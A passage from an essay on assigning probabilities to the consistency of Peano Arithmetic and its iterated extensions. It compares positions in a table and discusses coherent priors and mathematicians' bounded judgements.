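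The defenders claim that P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) should be 1, while the opponents accept any coherent value and ask for a separate reason to choose one. The difference becomes clearer with PA₁ and PA₂. As before, p₀ is the probability of Con(PA) given PA, and p₁ is the probability of Con(PA₁) given PA₁.

| Position | p₀ | p₁ | P(PA₂), if P(PA) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a theory fully commits one to its consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
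| Each step carries a 1% doubt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Accepting PA carries no further commitment | Any value | Any value | Anything from 0 to 0.99 |

In the first row, anyone who takes the first step has to take all the later ones too, because they accept PA₁ once they have added Con(PA). The second row, which looks more cautious, has a constant doubt at each step, and however small that doubt is, the product of the steps' probabilities tends to 0.

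Belief in PA's truth supports the first row. If PA is true of the ordinary numbers, then Con(PA) is true, and so are PA₁ and PA₂. Someone who gives probability 0.99 to PA being true must therefore give at least 0.99 to all three theories being true together. An opponent who wants a lower value has to accept PA in some other sense, for instance by accepting each axiom but not the general claim that everything PA proves is true. The finitist's attitude to PRA shows that this is possible. But most mathematicians accept PA because they think it describes the numbers, and for them the defenders' conclusion is right. Their certainty about Con(PA) given PA then comes from reading "given PA" as "given that PA is true", which assumes more than conditioning a formal prior on the axioms does.

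### The four questions

The most confident people in the LessWrong discussion gave Con(PA) a probability near 0.999, while the person who saw a 5% chance of a contradiction being found in their lifetime could not consistently go above 0.95. Given that PA is true, the probability of Con(PA) is 1.

Anyone who thinks PA is probably true gives it positive probability. Nelson, who thought he could prove PA inconsistent, did not accept it even as a description of the numbers.

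No one has an algorithm that reproduces mathematicians' judgements about Con(PA). These judgements come from a finite amount of thought, and nothing guarantees that they would converge with more thought. If they allow any chance of a real contradiction in PA, they are not coherent over PA either.

That incoherence lets people learn from bounded instances of Con(PA), which a reasoner with a coherent prior over PA cannot do. A longer search without a contradiction can raise their confidence, but how far it can rise depends on how likely they think it is that PA has an undiscoverable contradiction.
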